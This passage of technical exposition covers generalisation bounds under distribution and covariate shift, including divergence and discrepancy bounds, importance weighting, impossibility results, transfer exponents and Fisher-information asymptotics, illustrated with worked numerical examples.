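The margin for the divergence can be large. For the ten-feature linear classifier, with 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution and 95% confidence, the published theorem gives a margin of about 0.60. The lemma used to prove it supports a constant half as large, which would give 0.30. With a million inputs from each distribution, the two margins fall to 0.07 and 0.04.

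Estimating D is the classification problem of finding two models whose disagreements best separate source inputs from target inputs. If the best pair misclassifies a share e of two equally large samples, the estimated divergence is 1 − 2e. Ben-David and colleagues point out that finding the best pair is computationally intractable for linear classifiers. A practitioner can instead train an ordinary classifier to separate the two samples, but the divergence computed from its error may be too low to guarantee the theorem's bound.

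For complex models, D itself is often close to 1. Suppose a class contains both the network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise the hospital system and a model that always gives the same answer. These two disagree on nearly all images from one site and almost none from the other, so D is about 0.999 and the bound is vacuous for any amount of source data.

The joint error λ is a different kind of obstacle because estimating it requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough target labels would not need to adapt a source model. When they classify product reviews as positive or negative, they treat λ as negligible, arguing that one classifier probably works for all products because positive words stay positive from one product to the next. That is plausible for reviews, but it is a judgement about the target labels that cannot be checked with any amount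 of source data.

### A worked example with thresholds

Let the class contain every rule that labels numbers "yes" at or above some cutoff. Source inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and target inputs on [0.5, 1.5]. The same true cutoff determines the labels in both distributions, so covariate shift holds and the joint error is 0.

Two rules with different cutoffs disagree only on inputs between those cutoffs, so D is the largest difference between the source and target proportions in any interval. The interval from 0 to 0.5 contains half of the source inputs and no target inputs, and no interval has a larger difference, so D is 0.5. A rule with a source risk of 0 therefore has a target risk of at most 0.5. This calculation does not use the true cutoff, although the actual target risk depends heavily on it.

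Suppose the true cutoff is 0.3. If at least one source example falls between 0.3 and 0.5, any rule that fits the sample must have a cutoff below 0.5. Such a rule outputs "yes" on the whole target range, which is correct, so its target risk is 0. The chance that no source example falls between 0.3 and 0.5 is 0.8ⁿ, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 100 examples. The bound still allows a target risk of 0.5.

Now suppose the true cutoff is 1.0. Almost every source example has the label "no", and a cutoff of 1.5 fits all of them. That rule is wrong on every target input between 1.0 and 1.5, so its target risk is 0.5. The bound equals this risk, and even a billion source examples would not lower it.

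A different learner could do somewhat better. With only "no" labels up to 1.0, the true cutoff could be 1.0 or 1.5, and the source labels and target inputs are the same in both cases. Any label the learner gives to an input between 1.0 and 1.5 is wrong in one of the two cases. Its target risks in the two cases therefore add up to at least 0.5, so one of them is at least 0.25. A cutoff of 1.25 achieves 0.25 in both. Half of the penalty in the bound is therefore unavoidable here without target labels or a further assumption. The other half arises because the bound covers every rule that fits the source data, including the one with the highest target risk.

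### The discrepancy bound

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009) extend the divergence to other losses in *Domain Adaptation*. Their discrepancy is the largest change from source to target in the average loss between any two models' predictions. It equals D for right-or-wrong losses, but it also covers regression, where the size of the difference between predictions matters. They estimate it using Rademacher complexity, so the margin of error can adapt to the sample.

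They also replace the joint error. Let h_S be the best model in the class on the source and h_T the best on the target. For a symmetric loss that satisfies the triangle inequality, every model h satisfies

target risk of h ≤ target risk of h_T + L(h, h_S) + discrepancy + L(h_S, h_T),

where L is the average loss between two models' predictions on source inputs. The target risk of h_T is the lowest the class allows, so the other three terms bound the excess risk.

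The benefit is clearest when source and target are identical. Suppose the best model in the class errs on 10% of inputs and the learner has found it. The discrepancy bound then gives 0.10, the correct value. In the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, the source risk contributes 0.10 and the joint error another 0.20, so the limit is 0.30.

The discrepancy bound can also be higher, as in this example with a class of three models. Model A is perfect on the source and wrong on half of the target, model B is the reverse, and model C is wrong on 1% of each. The joint error is 0.02, attained by model C, and the divergence is about 0.5. For model C, the bound with the joint error gives about 0.5, while the discrepancy bound gives about 1 because it includes the 50% disagreement between A and B. Both are far above C's actual target risk of 0.01.

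Mansour and colleagues also propose reweighting the source examples to minimise the discrepancy, but they identify a limit. If a region where two models can disagree contains target inputs but no source examples, the discrepancy is at least that region's share of the target sample. In the threshold example, half of the target inputs lie above 1.0, so no reweighting can bring the discrepancy much below 0.5.

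Another of their theorems compares training on source data with training on target data, for methods such as support vector machines that penalise complex models. If the same method is trained once on the source sample and once on a labelled target sample, the losses of the two models on any single example differ by at most a constant times √(discrepancy / penalty strength). A stronger penalty pulls both models towards the same simple one and so reduces the difference, though both may then fit badly. The theorem assumes that the class contains the true target labelling and that the source examples follow the same labelling.

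### Importance weighting and multiplicative bounds

Under covariate shift with overlap, reweighting by the density ratio removes the systematic error but makes the estimate less stable, because a few heavily weighted examples can dominate it.

The average density ratio over target inputs, called V here, measures this instability. It equals the average squared weight over source inputs, and the variance of a weighted loss between 0 and 1 can therefore be no larger than V. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, combined this fact with Bernstein's inequality. For one fixed model and weights of at most M, with probability at least 1 − δ,

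target risk ≤ weighted empirical risk + √( 2V·ln(1/δ) / n ) + 2M·ln(1/δ) / 3n.

The main term is the same as for n/V examples from the target, and V is 1 when there is no shift. For a finite class, the union bound adds ln N to ln(1/δ), as before.

In the X-ray example, the weighted bound can be much tighter than an additive bound. If the view were the only difference between NIH and Stanford, V would be about 1.87, and 10,000 labelled NIH images would be worth about 5,400 from Stanford. The earlier hypothetical model has a source risk of 13.8% and a target risk of 18.4%. With 10,000 NIH images, the margin at 95% confidence is 3.4 percentage points, so the weighted bound is typically about 22%. If two models in the class disagree on exactly the front-to-back images, D is at least 0.45, and the additive bound is at least 59% even with infinitely many NIH images.

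The advantage disappears when source and target barely overlap. For whole images, with NIH as the source and Mount Sinai as the target, V is at least about 1,800, so 10,000 NIH images would be worth no more than six from Mount Sinai. Cortes and colleagues also prove a bound for a whole class when the weights have no upper limit but V is finite. This bound falls roughly like n^(−3/8), a little slower than the usual 1/√n. If V is infinite, neither bound gives any guarantee.

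All of this assumes that the weights are correct and that the relation between input and label has not changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) constructs two cases, one where reweighting is the right choice and one where it is the wrong choice. This time the rules answer "yes" below a cutoff. Source inputs are uniform on [0, 1], with the label "no" between 0.7 and 0.9 and "yes" elsewhere, so no rule in the class fits perfectly. Target inputs are uniform on [0.9, 1].

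Ordinary training picks a cutoff near 0.7, which has a source risk of 0.1, and answers "no" on every target input. Reweighted training looks only at source examples above 0.9 and answers "yes" on practically every target input. If covariate shift holds, "yes" is correct, so ordinary training is always wrong and reweighted training almost never. If the target labels are "no" instead, the outcomes are reversed. The labelled source data and the unlabelled target inputs are the same in both cases, so they cannot reveal which method to use. (For misspecified models with a fixed number of parameters, large-sample theory studies the same choice as weighted maximum likelihood.)

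### Why no learner can do without the shift terms

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues examine three assumptions, namely covariate shift, a small divergence and a small joint error. The last two together are sufficient for learning, and the theorems show that covariate shift cannot replace either of them, for any learning algorithm. The bounds above may seem pessimistic, but these results rule out the explanation that they cover every model, and the explanation that most of them ignore what a learner could do with unlabelled target inputs.

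A small divergence does not guarantee low error on the target. Suppose the source inputs are the odd thousandths between 0 and 1 (0.001, 0.003 and so on), all labelled "no", and the target inputs are the even thousandths, all labelled "yes". Every interval contains nearly the same share of both, so D for cutoff rules is only about 0.002. Covariate shift also holds, because no input occurs in both distributions and so none has two different labels. But a cutoff rule that fits the source is wrong on nearly all of the target.

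Distrusting the source labels does not protect the learner, because the target labels could equally be all "no" and the learner would have the same data. Whatever it answers, its target risks in the two cases add up to 1, so its risk is at least 0.5 in one of them. Therefore, however many labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs the learner has, some labelling gives it a target risk of at least 0.5 with probability at least 1/2, as the theorem states.

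The same construction works when the joint error is small but the divergence is large. All target inputs now lie in a narrow strip that contains few source inputs. Mislabelling every source input in the strip adds little to a model's source error, so the joint error is small whichever labels the target has. The learner again cannot tell which labels those are.

In both constructions, source and target inputs never coincide, so overlap fails. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues note that giving each target input a very small probability under the source would restore overlap without changing the phenomenon. Overlap would still make a difference in the limit, because a large enough source sample would contain every target point with its correct label. But for any sample size fixed in advance, the added probabilities can be so small that the sample almost certainly misses all the target points. Overlap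 therefore allows an asymptotic guarantee for each such pair of distributions, but no single sample size works for all pairs.

How much this matters in practice depends on whether real labels behave like those in the example of odd and even thousandths. In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that a labelling can fit the class on the source and be far from it on the target. They doubt that this happens in realistic problems with a rich enough class, because the labelling is usually about equally simple in both distributions. That is a reasonable argument for assuming a small joint error, but simple labels do not remove the divergence penalty. In the first threshold example, a single cutoff determines every label, yet no learner can guarantee a target risk below 0.25.

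### Transfer exponents: when shift slows learning

In some cases between a harmless shift and an impossible one, source data suffice but each new example helps less. Suppose the target inputs are uniform on [0, 1] with a true cutoff of 0.5, and the source has density 4|x − 0.5| on the same range, so source examples are rare near the cutoff, where the learner needs them. A learned cutoff that is off by ε misclassifies a share ε of the target but only 2ε² of the source, so a source risk of 0.0002 corresponds to a target risk of 0.01. Halving the target risk therefore requires cutting the source risk to a quarter.

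The target risk goes to zero in this case, but neither of the earlier bounds shows it. Since some rule in the class is perfect, the source risk falls like 1/n and the target risk like 1/√n. The additive bound never falls below D, which is 0.25. The weighted bound gives no guarantee, because the density ratio grows without limit near the cutoff and V is infinite.

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2019), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, generalise this with a transfer exponent ρ. It satisfies, for some constant C and every model in the class,

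(target excess risk)^ρ ≤ C · (source excess risk).

If the source excess risk falls like n^(−r), the target excess risk falls at least as fast as n^(−r/ρ). In the example ρ is 2, so a source rate of 1/n guarantees a target rate of 1/√n. With ρ = 1, the shift increases the bound by only a constant factor. A matching lower bound rules out better rates in the worst case for any learner using source data alone. In the earlier example with source inputs on [0, 1] and target inputs on [0.5, 1.5], a finite exponent exists when the true cutoff is 0.3. None exists when the cutoff is 1.0, since a rule can then have zero source excess risk and still be wrong on half of the target.

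Kpotufe and Martinet (*Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, 2018) had already defined an exponent γ from the inputs alone. The definition requires that the source probability of a small ball of radius r around a typical target input is at least a constant times r^γ times the ball's target probability. To see the effect of γ, suppose a method averages the labels of nearby examples. Suppose also that inputs have k features, the target fills the space evenly, and the probability of the label changes smoothly with the input.

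1. A ball of radius r contains about n·r^(k+γ) source examples.
2. Averaging their labels leaves random error of about 1/√(n·r^(k+γ)).
3. The examples lie up to r away from the input of interest, which adds a systematic error of about r.
4. The best radius balances the two errors, and both are then about n^(−1/(2+k+γ)).

Shift therefore has the same effect on the rate as γ additional features. With one feature, dividing the error by 10 takes 1,000 times as much data without shift and 10,000 times as much when γ = 1.

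Transfer exponents describe the effect of shift more accurately than a fixed penalty, but they are harder to use. We can estimate the divergence from unlabelled inputs, whereas ρ depends on the target labels. Even with a favourable exponent, the bound may give no useful guarantee at realistic sample sizes if the constant C is very large.

### How many target labels replace the source data

Even a few labelled target examples change the problem, because they carry information about the joint error. Ben-David and colleagues analyse a learner that minimises a mixture, with weight α on the empirical risk on the target and 1 − α on that on the source. Up to constants and logarithms, for n_T target examples, n_S source examples and VC dimension d, its target excess risk is at most

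√( d·( α²/n_T + (1 − α)²/n_S ) ) + (1 − α)·(D + λ).

Putting more weight on the target reduces the penalty for shift but relies more on the smaller sample. The best α has a sharp transition and equals 1 once n_T reaches about d/(D + λ)². From then on, the learner should ignore the source data, however plentiful they are. With d = 1,601 and D + λ = 0.715, which the researchers chose to resemble their review data, this happens at about 3,130 target examples.

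The exact number is unreliable because it comes from minimising an upper bound with simplified constants. At 3,130 target examples, the approximate sampling term √(d/n_T) is also 0.715, so the rule compares two quantities that are both too large to be very informative about the actual error. The reasoning behind the rule is still sound. A biased source can reduce the error only to some floor, and enough target data will eventually bring the error below it.

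Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, describe a simpler rule. It estimates D + λ from the labelled data and pools all examples equally if the estimate is small compared with √(d/n_T). Otherwise it uses only the target examples. The excess risk is then at most of the order of

√( d/(n_S + n_T) ) + min( D + λ, √(d/n_T) ).

The penalty for shift is therefore at most a constant times the error the learner would have with the target data alone. More source data shrink the first term, but only target labels can lower this limit on the penalty.

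### Recent bounds and what they assume

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 try to make the shift terms easier to estimate or to reduce them through training. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* proposed a bound that also works without overlap, and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* gives its current form. It measures covariate shift by the cost of transporting the source inputs to the target inputs, meaning the average distance they have to move plus a small correction that makes the best pairing unique. Concept shift is then the average difference between the label distributions of paired inputs. The bound is

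target risk ≤ source risk + a·(covariate shift) + b·(concept shift),

where a depends on how fast the model's output and the loss can change, and b on how fast the loss changes with the label.

This bound requires a model whose output changes at a limited rate. A cutoff rule jumps from "no" to "yes", so the bound does not apply to it. A smoothed rule that rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.1 has a maximum slope of 10. In the first threshold example, the inputs move by 0.5 on average, so under absolute loss the covariate term alone is 10 × 0.5 = 5, which is above the worst possible error.

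The concept shift term is well defined without overlap, but pairing different inputs means it no longer distinguishes a changed labelling rule from a changed set of inputs. With a true cutoff of 1.0, all source labels in that example are "no" and half of the target labels are "yes". Any pairing therefore gives a concept shift of 0.5, even though the rule relating labels to inputs is the same in both distributions.

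Estimating it requires labelled target examples, which can be used with Hoeffding's inequality to bound a fixed model's target risk directly. The bound is therefore more useful for diagnosing a shift than for certifying a model. Label noise also biases the estimate upwards. If 10% of the labels in each distribution are flipped at random and nothing else differs, two correctly paired examples have different labels 18% of the time, so the estimate approaches 0.18 instead of 0.

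The convergence guarantees for the two estimators hold only beyond some unspecified sample size, so they do not make the formula a finite-sample bound. One guarantee covers covariate shift and omits the correction to the transport cost, while the other covers concept shift and requires it.

In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) ask how much a learner gains by preparing for a shift during training. They also measure shift by transport distance, and they assume that the loss changes at a rate of at most L. For ordinary training, their upper bound on the target excess risk includes L times the distance between source and target. They show by example that this linear dependence cannot be improved.

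Distributionally robust training instead minimises the worst risk over all distributions within distance r of the source sample. The shift term in its bound depends only on the distance from that set to the target. For example, with a shift of 0.5 and r = 0.3, that distance is 0.2. The bound also contains a penalty that grows with r, because the training also covers shifts that do not occur. Robust satisficing accepts a somewhat higher loss on the source so that the loss grows more slowly with distance from the source.

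Both methods reduce the penalty only with a well-chosen setting, which requires partial knowledge of the shift. Li and colleagues find that distributionally robust training has the advantage when the shift's size is known but its direction is not. Robust satisficing can be better when the direction is known and the shift is much larger than expected. For both methods, the bound also includes the difference between the lowest achievable risks on source and target, which does not shrink as the sample grows.

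In other settings the target does not exist yet when the model is trained. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, models a world that switches between a calm and a crisis state, with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. If it is calm now and the chance of a crisis in the next step is p, a model trained on data with a crisis share of π satisfies

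future risk − training-mixture risk = (p − π)·(crisis risk − calm risk).

If a model errs on 5% of calm cases and 40% of crisis cases, its expected error rises by 2.8 percentage points when the probability of a crisis goes from 2% in training to 10% in future. This gap disappears if the share of crises in training matches their future probability. When the training data come only from calm periods, Poudel proves that for some pairs of possible crises, every learner has an excess risk that no sample size can remove. Calm data look the same whichever crisis is coming, just as the data in the threshold example look the same under either cutoff.

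The states also last for a while, so successive observations repeat much of the same information. If a calm day turns into a crisis with probability 0.01 and a crisis day turns calm with probability 0.05, Poudel's formula divides 2,000 trading days, about eight years, into only 12 nearly independent blocks. The sampling term at 95% confidence is then about 1.2, so the bound is vacuous even without a penalty for shift.

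Using p in practice requires forecasting how often crises will occur. On 25 years of stock-index data, the rank correlation between the penalty and the size of the gap was 0.729 when Poudel used the crisis share that occurred, and 0.084 when he estimated it from the training period. The higher correlation arises partly because the penalty and the gap both contain the same change in crisis share. The lower one is more relevant to someone about to deploy a model, who has data only from the training period.

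## Large-sample theory for a model of fixed size

Under covariate shift, the target excess risk of a model with a fixed number of parameters falls to zero as the source sample grows, provided the model class contains the true relation between input and label and the source data determine every parameter. Large-sample theory gives an approximate value for this risk instead of an upper bound, even when source and target inputs never overlap. If the class does not contain the true relation, the same training method can converge to a model that performs poorly on the target, and more source data will not correct it.

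### Maximum likelihood and Fisher information

The theory covers models that give each possible label y a probability, or probability density, f(y | x; β), where x is the input and β the parameters. The log loss is −ln f(y | x; β), which is high when the model gives the observed label a low probability. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. This minimises the average log loss on the sample, so it is empirical risk minimisation with the log loss. For linear regression with normal noise of variance 1, the log loss is half the squared error plus a constant, so maximum likelihood is least squares.

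Suppose the model is correct, meaning that some parameters β* give the true label probabilities. Then β* has the lowest risk under every distribution of inputs. In *Lecture 3*, Tian (2024) derives this one input at a time. For a given input, the average log loss under β minus the average under β* equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two label distributions, which is never negative, so its average over source or target inputs is never negative either. Minimising source risk is therefore a way to estimate the parameters that are also best on the target.

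Fisher information describes how sharply the risk rises as the parameters move away from β*. It is the matrix of average second derivatives of the log loss at β*. The average depends on the inputs, so there is a source version I_S and a target version I_T. For least squares with unit noise, the entry for features i and j is the average product of those two features. If a feature hardly varies at the source, its diagonal entry in I_S is small and the source data provide little information about its coefficient. That coefficient can still strongly affect the target risk if the feature varies widely at the target.

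### Deriving the excess risk

Let the model have k parameters, and let β̂ be the maximum likelihood estimate from n source examples. The derivation has four steps.

1. At β*, the gradient of the average log loss on the sample is an average of n independent terms with mean zero. For a correct model, the covariance of each term is I_S. By the central limit theorem, the gradient g is approximately normal with covariance I_S/n.
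2. At β̂ the gradient is zero. Near β* it changes at a rate of about I_S, so 0 ≈ g + I_S(β̂ − β*). The parameter error is therefore about −I_S⁻¹g, which is approximately normal with mean zero and covariance I_S⁻¹/n.
3. Expand the target risk around β*. The first-order term vanishes because β* also minimises the target risk. What remains is ½(β̂ − β*)ᵀ I_T (β̂ − β*).
4. Average this over the normal distribution from step 2.

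The result is

target excess risk ≈ Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / 2n,

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Without shift the two matrices are equal, the trace is k, and the excess risk is about k/2n. Shift therefore multiplies the number of examples needed by Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/k and adds no penalty that remains as n grows.

Suppose a linear regression has noise of variance 1 and ten independent, normally distributed features, each with mean 0 and variance 1 at the source. On the target, one feature has variance 100 and the others are unchanged. I_S is then the identity matrix, and the diagonal of I_T has one entry of 100 and nine of 1, so the trace is 109. With n = 10,000, the excess log loss is about 109/20,000, or 0.0055, compared with 0.0005 without shift. The learner therefore needs about eleven times as much data to reach the same accuracy.

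The normal approximation also describes how much the excess varies between training samples. It varies widely because nearly all of it comes from the error in one coefficient. The excess is above 0.02 in about one sample in twenty.

The formula requires an invertible I_S but not overlap between the source and target inputs. Suppose that y is a linear function of x plus unit noise, that source inputs are uniform on [0, 1], and that target inputs are uniform on [1, 2]. For a line with an intercept, the trace is 14, compared with 2 when there is no shift, so reaching the same error takes seven times as many samples. Extrapolation works here because the model is correct, which means the same line holds on both ranges.

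### Weighted and unweighted likelihood

Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) compares ordinary maximum likelihood with versions that weight each example's log loss. The density ratio is the best weight in large samples if the model is misspecified, but equal weights are best if the model is correct. At moderate sample sizes the best choice can lie between the two, and Shimodaira proposed selecting it with an estimate of the target loss.

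Weighting by the density ratio makes the training loss match the target risk on average. This is unnecessary when the model is correct, because β* already minimises the unweighted risk, and unequal weights make the estimate less precise. In a regression through the origin with a single normal feature, whose variance is 1 at the source and 1.5 on the target, density-ratio weights raise the large-sample excess risk by 54% compared with equal weights. At a target variance of 1.9, they make it twelve times as large. At target variances of 2 or more, the density ratio has an infinite second moment, and the usual variance formula for the weighted estimate is also infinite.

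The ten-feature example has a target variance of 100, which is well past this point. The finite-sample bounds for importance weighting depend on that second moment, so they give no guarantee here, yet ordinary least squares has an excess log loss of only 0.0055. The excess loss is this small only because the model is correct.

A common compromise between equal weights and the full density ratio is to weight each example by the density ratio raised to a power λ, where λ = 0 gives equal weights and λ = 1 gives the full ratio. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, prove that weighted least squares has a normal limit for each fixed λ, provided certain averages involving the density ratio to the power 2λ are finite. When λ = ½, that power is 1, and averaging over the source with the density ratio as weight is the same as averaging over the target. For a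 correct linear model, the condition then requires little more than finite variance of the features on both distributions.

Under a mild shift, with a target variance of 1.5, half-strength weights raise the excess risk by 6%, compared with 54% for full-strength weights. In the ten-feature example, half-strength weights satisfy the theorem's condition, so the limiting variance is finite, but it is large enough that the excess risk is nearly 120 times that of the unweighted fit.

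### A finite-sample theorem of the same form

The formula describes a limit, and Shimodaira's optimality result compares only weighted likelihood estimates with one another. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, address both limitations. They prove that once n passes a threshold, ordinary maximum likelihood satisfies, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

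target excess risk ≤ c · Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) · ln(k/δ) / n.

The bound has the right dependence on the shift and on n, but the theorem does not give the value of the constant c, which is the same for all problems. The bound therefore can't show whether the excess in the ten-feature example is 0.006 or 0.06. For ten parameters and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 5.3. The theorem does not require the density ratio to be bounded.

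Under their lower bound, for large enough n and any learning method, some true parameters in a given neighbourhood make the expected excess risk at least Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(50n). The theorem fixes both input distributions, so the bound applies even to a learner that knows them exactly. Unlabelled target inputs can therefore reduce the expected excess risk of ordinary maximum likelihood by at most a constant factor, up to the logarithm in the upper bound. In the ten-feature example, the lower bound is 0.0002, one twenty-fifth of the large-sample value.

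Besides a correct model, the upper bound has three conditions:

- The first and second derivatives of the average loss must settle near their expected values at the usual rates as the sample grows.
- The third derivative of the loss must have an upper limit over all source and target inputs. This controls the error of the quadratic expansion. Linear regression meets the condition trivially because its third derivative is zero.
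- The average loss on the sample must have a single local minimum. Ge and colleagues relax this for phase retrieval, where the label is the square of a linear function plus noise and changing the sign of every parameter leaves the predictions unchanged.

The lower bound requires conditions on the whole distribution instead of the sample. The Fisher information must be invertible and change gradually with the parameters, and the excess risk must be convex.

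The optimality result also needs a model of fixed size. Ge and colleagues cite work on kernel regression, a method whose flexibility can grow with the data, in which unweighted training is provably suboptimal under covariate shift. (Models with as many parameters as data points need a different limit altogether.)

### How large the sample has to be

Ge and colleagues calculate the threshold for three kinds of model. In linear regression, target inputs have a different mean and scale from source inputs. In the other two, source inputs lie on a sphere of radius √k, and target inputs lie on the same sphere moved by a distance r in a direction that does not affect the labels.

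| Model | Threshold, without constants and a logarithm | Value for k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, small change in the mean | k | 10 |
| Linear regression, very large change in the mean | k³ | 1,000 |
| Logistic regression | k⁴(1 + r⁶) | 7.3 million for r = 3 |
| Phase retrieval | k⁸(1 + r⁸) | 660 billion for r = 3 |

The threshold can grow much faster than the excess risk. For logistic regression, the bound on excess risk is proportional to k + r², so moving the sphere by 3 raises that sum from 10 to 19 but multiplies the threshold by 730. The factor of r⁶ arises because the limit on the third derivative grows like r³ and is squared in the threshold. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their logistic threshold may be higher than necessary, because it comes from a general theorem.

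In the ten-feature linear example we can compare the threshold with the truth. Their general formula gives about 1,000, which the factor ln(k/δ) raises to about 5,500 for δ = 0.05, and an unspecified constant multiplies this again. It is unclear whether 10,000 examples are enough for the theorem to apply. But for normally distributed features the expected excess log loss is exactly

109 / (2(n − 11)) for n > 11.

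The approximation 109/2n is 0.1% too low at 10,000 examples and 11% too low at 100. At 20 examples it is less than half the true value. A hundred examples are therefore enough for a fairly good approximation, and the theorem's threshold is as high as it is mostly because of the method of proof.

The approximation can fail at much larger sample sizes for other inputs. Suppose a yes-or-no feature is present in one source input in 10,000 and in half of the target inputs. With 10,000 source examples, the formula gives an excess log loss of about 0.25, but 37% of source samples of that size contain no example with the feature, which leaves its coefficient undetermined. The formula does not reflect this possibility. The theorem of Ge and colleagues does exclude this sample size, because its threshold grows with the square of the largest eigenvalue of I_S⁻¹, here about 100 million. The threshold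 is again too cautious, since 100,000 examples would contain about ten with the feature.

### When the model is wrong

The derivation relied twice on the model being correctly specified, once to show that the source and target have the same best parameters and once to remove the first-order term from the target expansion. Both steps fail for a misspecified model.

Suppose y = x² without noise, and we fit a line to inputs spread uniformly over [0, 1]. With infinite data, least squares gives the line x − 1/6, which has a mean squared error of 1/180, or 0.0056, and explains 94% of the variance in y. On inputs uniform over [1, 2], the same line has a mean squared error of 1.34. The best line for [1, 2], 3x − 13/6, has an error of only 0.0056 there, so the whole increase is excess risk, and it does not shrink with n.

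This can be hard to detect from source data. With unit noise added to y, the curvature raises the source error of the best line only from 1 to 1.0056. A standard 5% significance test for curvature would need about 1,400 source examples to detect it 80% of the time. At that sample size, the formula for a correct line gives an excess squared error on the target of 14/1,400, or 0.01, while the actual value is about 1.33.

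Ge and colleagues argue that the correctly specified case is becoming more relevant because modern models are flexible enough to contain almost any true relation. This is partly right, since adding x² as a feature would fix the example completely. But more flexible models usually have more parameters, and the theory needs n to be large compared with a power of k. For logistic regression with a million features, the published threshold is at least 10²⁴ examples. Approximating the true relation closely on the source is also not enough, since the line in the example differs from x² by at most 1/6 on [0, 1] but by 2.2 at x = 2.

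### When weighting helps

Density-ratio weights can move a misspecified model towards its best parameters on the target, but only if the source distribution covers the target inputs. In the example above, the source has no inputs between 1 and 2.

Now let the source inputs be uniform on [0, 2] and keep the target on [1, 2]. The density ratio is 2 above 1 and 0 below, so the weighted fit uses only the upper half of the data. With infinite data, it is the best line for the target and has a squared error of 0.0056. The unweighted fit is a compromise between the two halves and has an error of 0.089, sixteen times as much.

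With finite data, ignoring half the examples increases the variance of the fit. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5, the excess squared error on the target is about 1/12 + 50/n without weights and 100/n with them.

| Source examples | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 600 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.088 | 0.010 |

Below 600 examples, the wrong but more stable fit is better. This is the situation between the two extremes that Shimodaira described. The threshold depends on the noise, the shift and the size of the misspecification, and practitioners usually don't know how misspecified their model is.

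Experiments give similarly mixed results. Kimura and Hino (2023), in *Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation*, fitted a line to noisy data from y = x² with overlapping inputs, and full weighting reduced the mean squared error on the target from 160 to 34. They also trained support vector machines, a flexible kind of classifier, on five standard datasets split to create a known covariate shift. Full weighting lowered the average error rate on three of them, for example from 33.5% to 22.1% on a credit-approval dataset. On the other two it raised the rate, from 33.2% to 37.2% on diabetes records and from 38.3% to 41.2% on breast-cancer records. Each figure averages ten trials, and most of the differences are smaller than the spread between trials.

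The splits were severe enough to explain why weighting could hurt. Kimura and Hino assigned examples to source or target by their position along a random direction. Under their formula, a source example one standard deviation from the dividing line has about 1/9,000,000 of the weight of an example on the line. The weighted classifier therefore learned mostly from the few source examples near the line.

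Zhang and colleagues fit the model at several weighting strengths λ, using density ratios estimated from unlabelled target inputs, and average the fits instead of choosing one. For a misspecified model, they prove that the excess error approaches that of the best average of those fits. If the model is correct and the method's penalty on variance grows with the sample size, the averaging weights concentrate near λ = 0, as they should. Both results are asymptotic and assume that the density ratio is bounded, so they do not cover the ten-feature example.

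Ge and colleagues also prove a finite-sample bound for full weighting that allows misspecification. Once n exceeds a threshold, the bound again falls like 1/n up to a logarithmic factor, but it too requires a bounded density ratio. Their matching lower bound covers only specially constructed cases, so full weighting may not be the best method for misspecified models in general.

### Estimating target error under a known covariate shift

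The formulas above describe excess risk, not the target risk. Under covariate shift, one can still estimate the target risk without target labels by using source labels and target inputs. Methods for doing so differ in whether they rely on overlap or on a correct model.

Shimodaira's criterion relies on overlap. In the notation of Kimura and Hino, and divided by 2n, it is

estimated target risk = (average of density ratio × log loss on the source sample) + Tr(J H⁻¹)/n.

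The first term is the weighted training loss, which tends to be too low because training fits the parameters to the same examples. The second term corrects for this. H is the average second derivative of the training loss, including any weights. J is the average product of two gradients, one of the log loss weighted by the density ratio and one of the training loss. In practice, one estimates both matrices from the sample.

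For an unweighted fit of a correct model, J is I_T and H is I_S, so the correction is Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n. This is twice the excess risk because, on average, the training loss is Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(2n) below the best attainable target risk and the learned model's target risk is the same amount above it. Without shift, the correction becomes k/n, as in Akaike's information criterion, which is used to compare models.

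The criterion does not assume a correct model, and its bias shrinks faster than 1/n. It can therefore help to choose λ, by calculating the estimate for several values and picking the one that gives the lowest estimate. But density-ratio weights are unstable, which makes the estimate unstable too. *Posterior Covariance Information Criterion for Weighted Inference* (Iba and Yano, 2021) develops a Bayesian counterpart that needs only one run of the usual sampling algorithm. The counterpart's bias also vanishes in large samples, including for some models whose Fisher information is not invertible.

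*Estimation of prediction error with known covariate shift* (Xu and Tibshirani, 2022) instead uses a parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data from the fitted model.

1. Fit the model to the source data.
2. Use the fitted model to simulate new labels for the source inputs and for the target inputs.
3. Refit the model to the source inputs with their simulated labels.
4. Measure the refitted model's error on the simulated target labels.
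5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and average the errors.

No step uses the density ratio, so the method works without overlap. For least squares with a correct model, the quantity it estimates has a closed form. If the noise variance is σ² and the target features have mean zero, the expected squared error is

σ² + (σ²/n) · Tr(Σ̂⁻¹Σ),

where Σ̂ is the matrix of average feature products in the source sample and Σ is the same matrix for the target. This is the Fisher-information formula in units of squared error, with the noise added. In the ten-feature example it gives about 1.011.

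In simulations with covariate shift, Xu and Tibshirani compared two versions of their bootstrap method with cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the source data for testing. For least squares, the average bias was 77% of the mean test error for cross-validation and about 6% for both bootstrap versions. The improvement was smaller for logistic regression with 50 features and a penalty on large coefficients, where the bias was 54% for cross-validation and 37% and 23% for the bootstrap versions.

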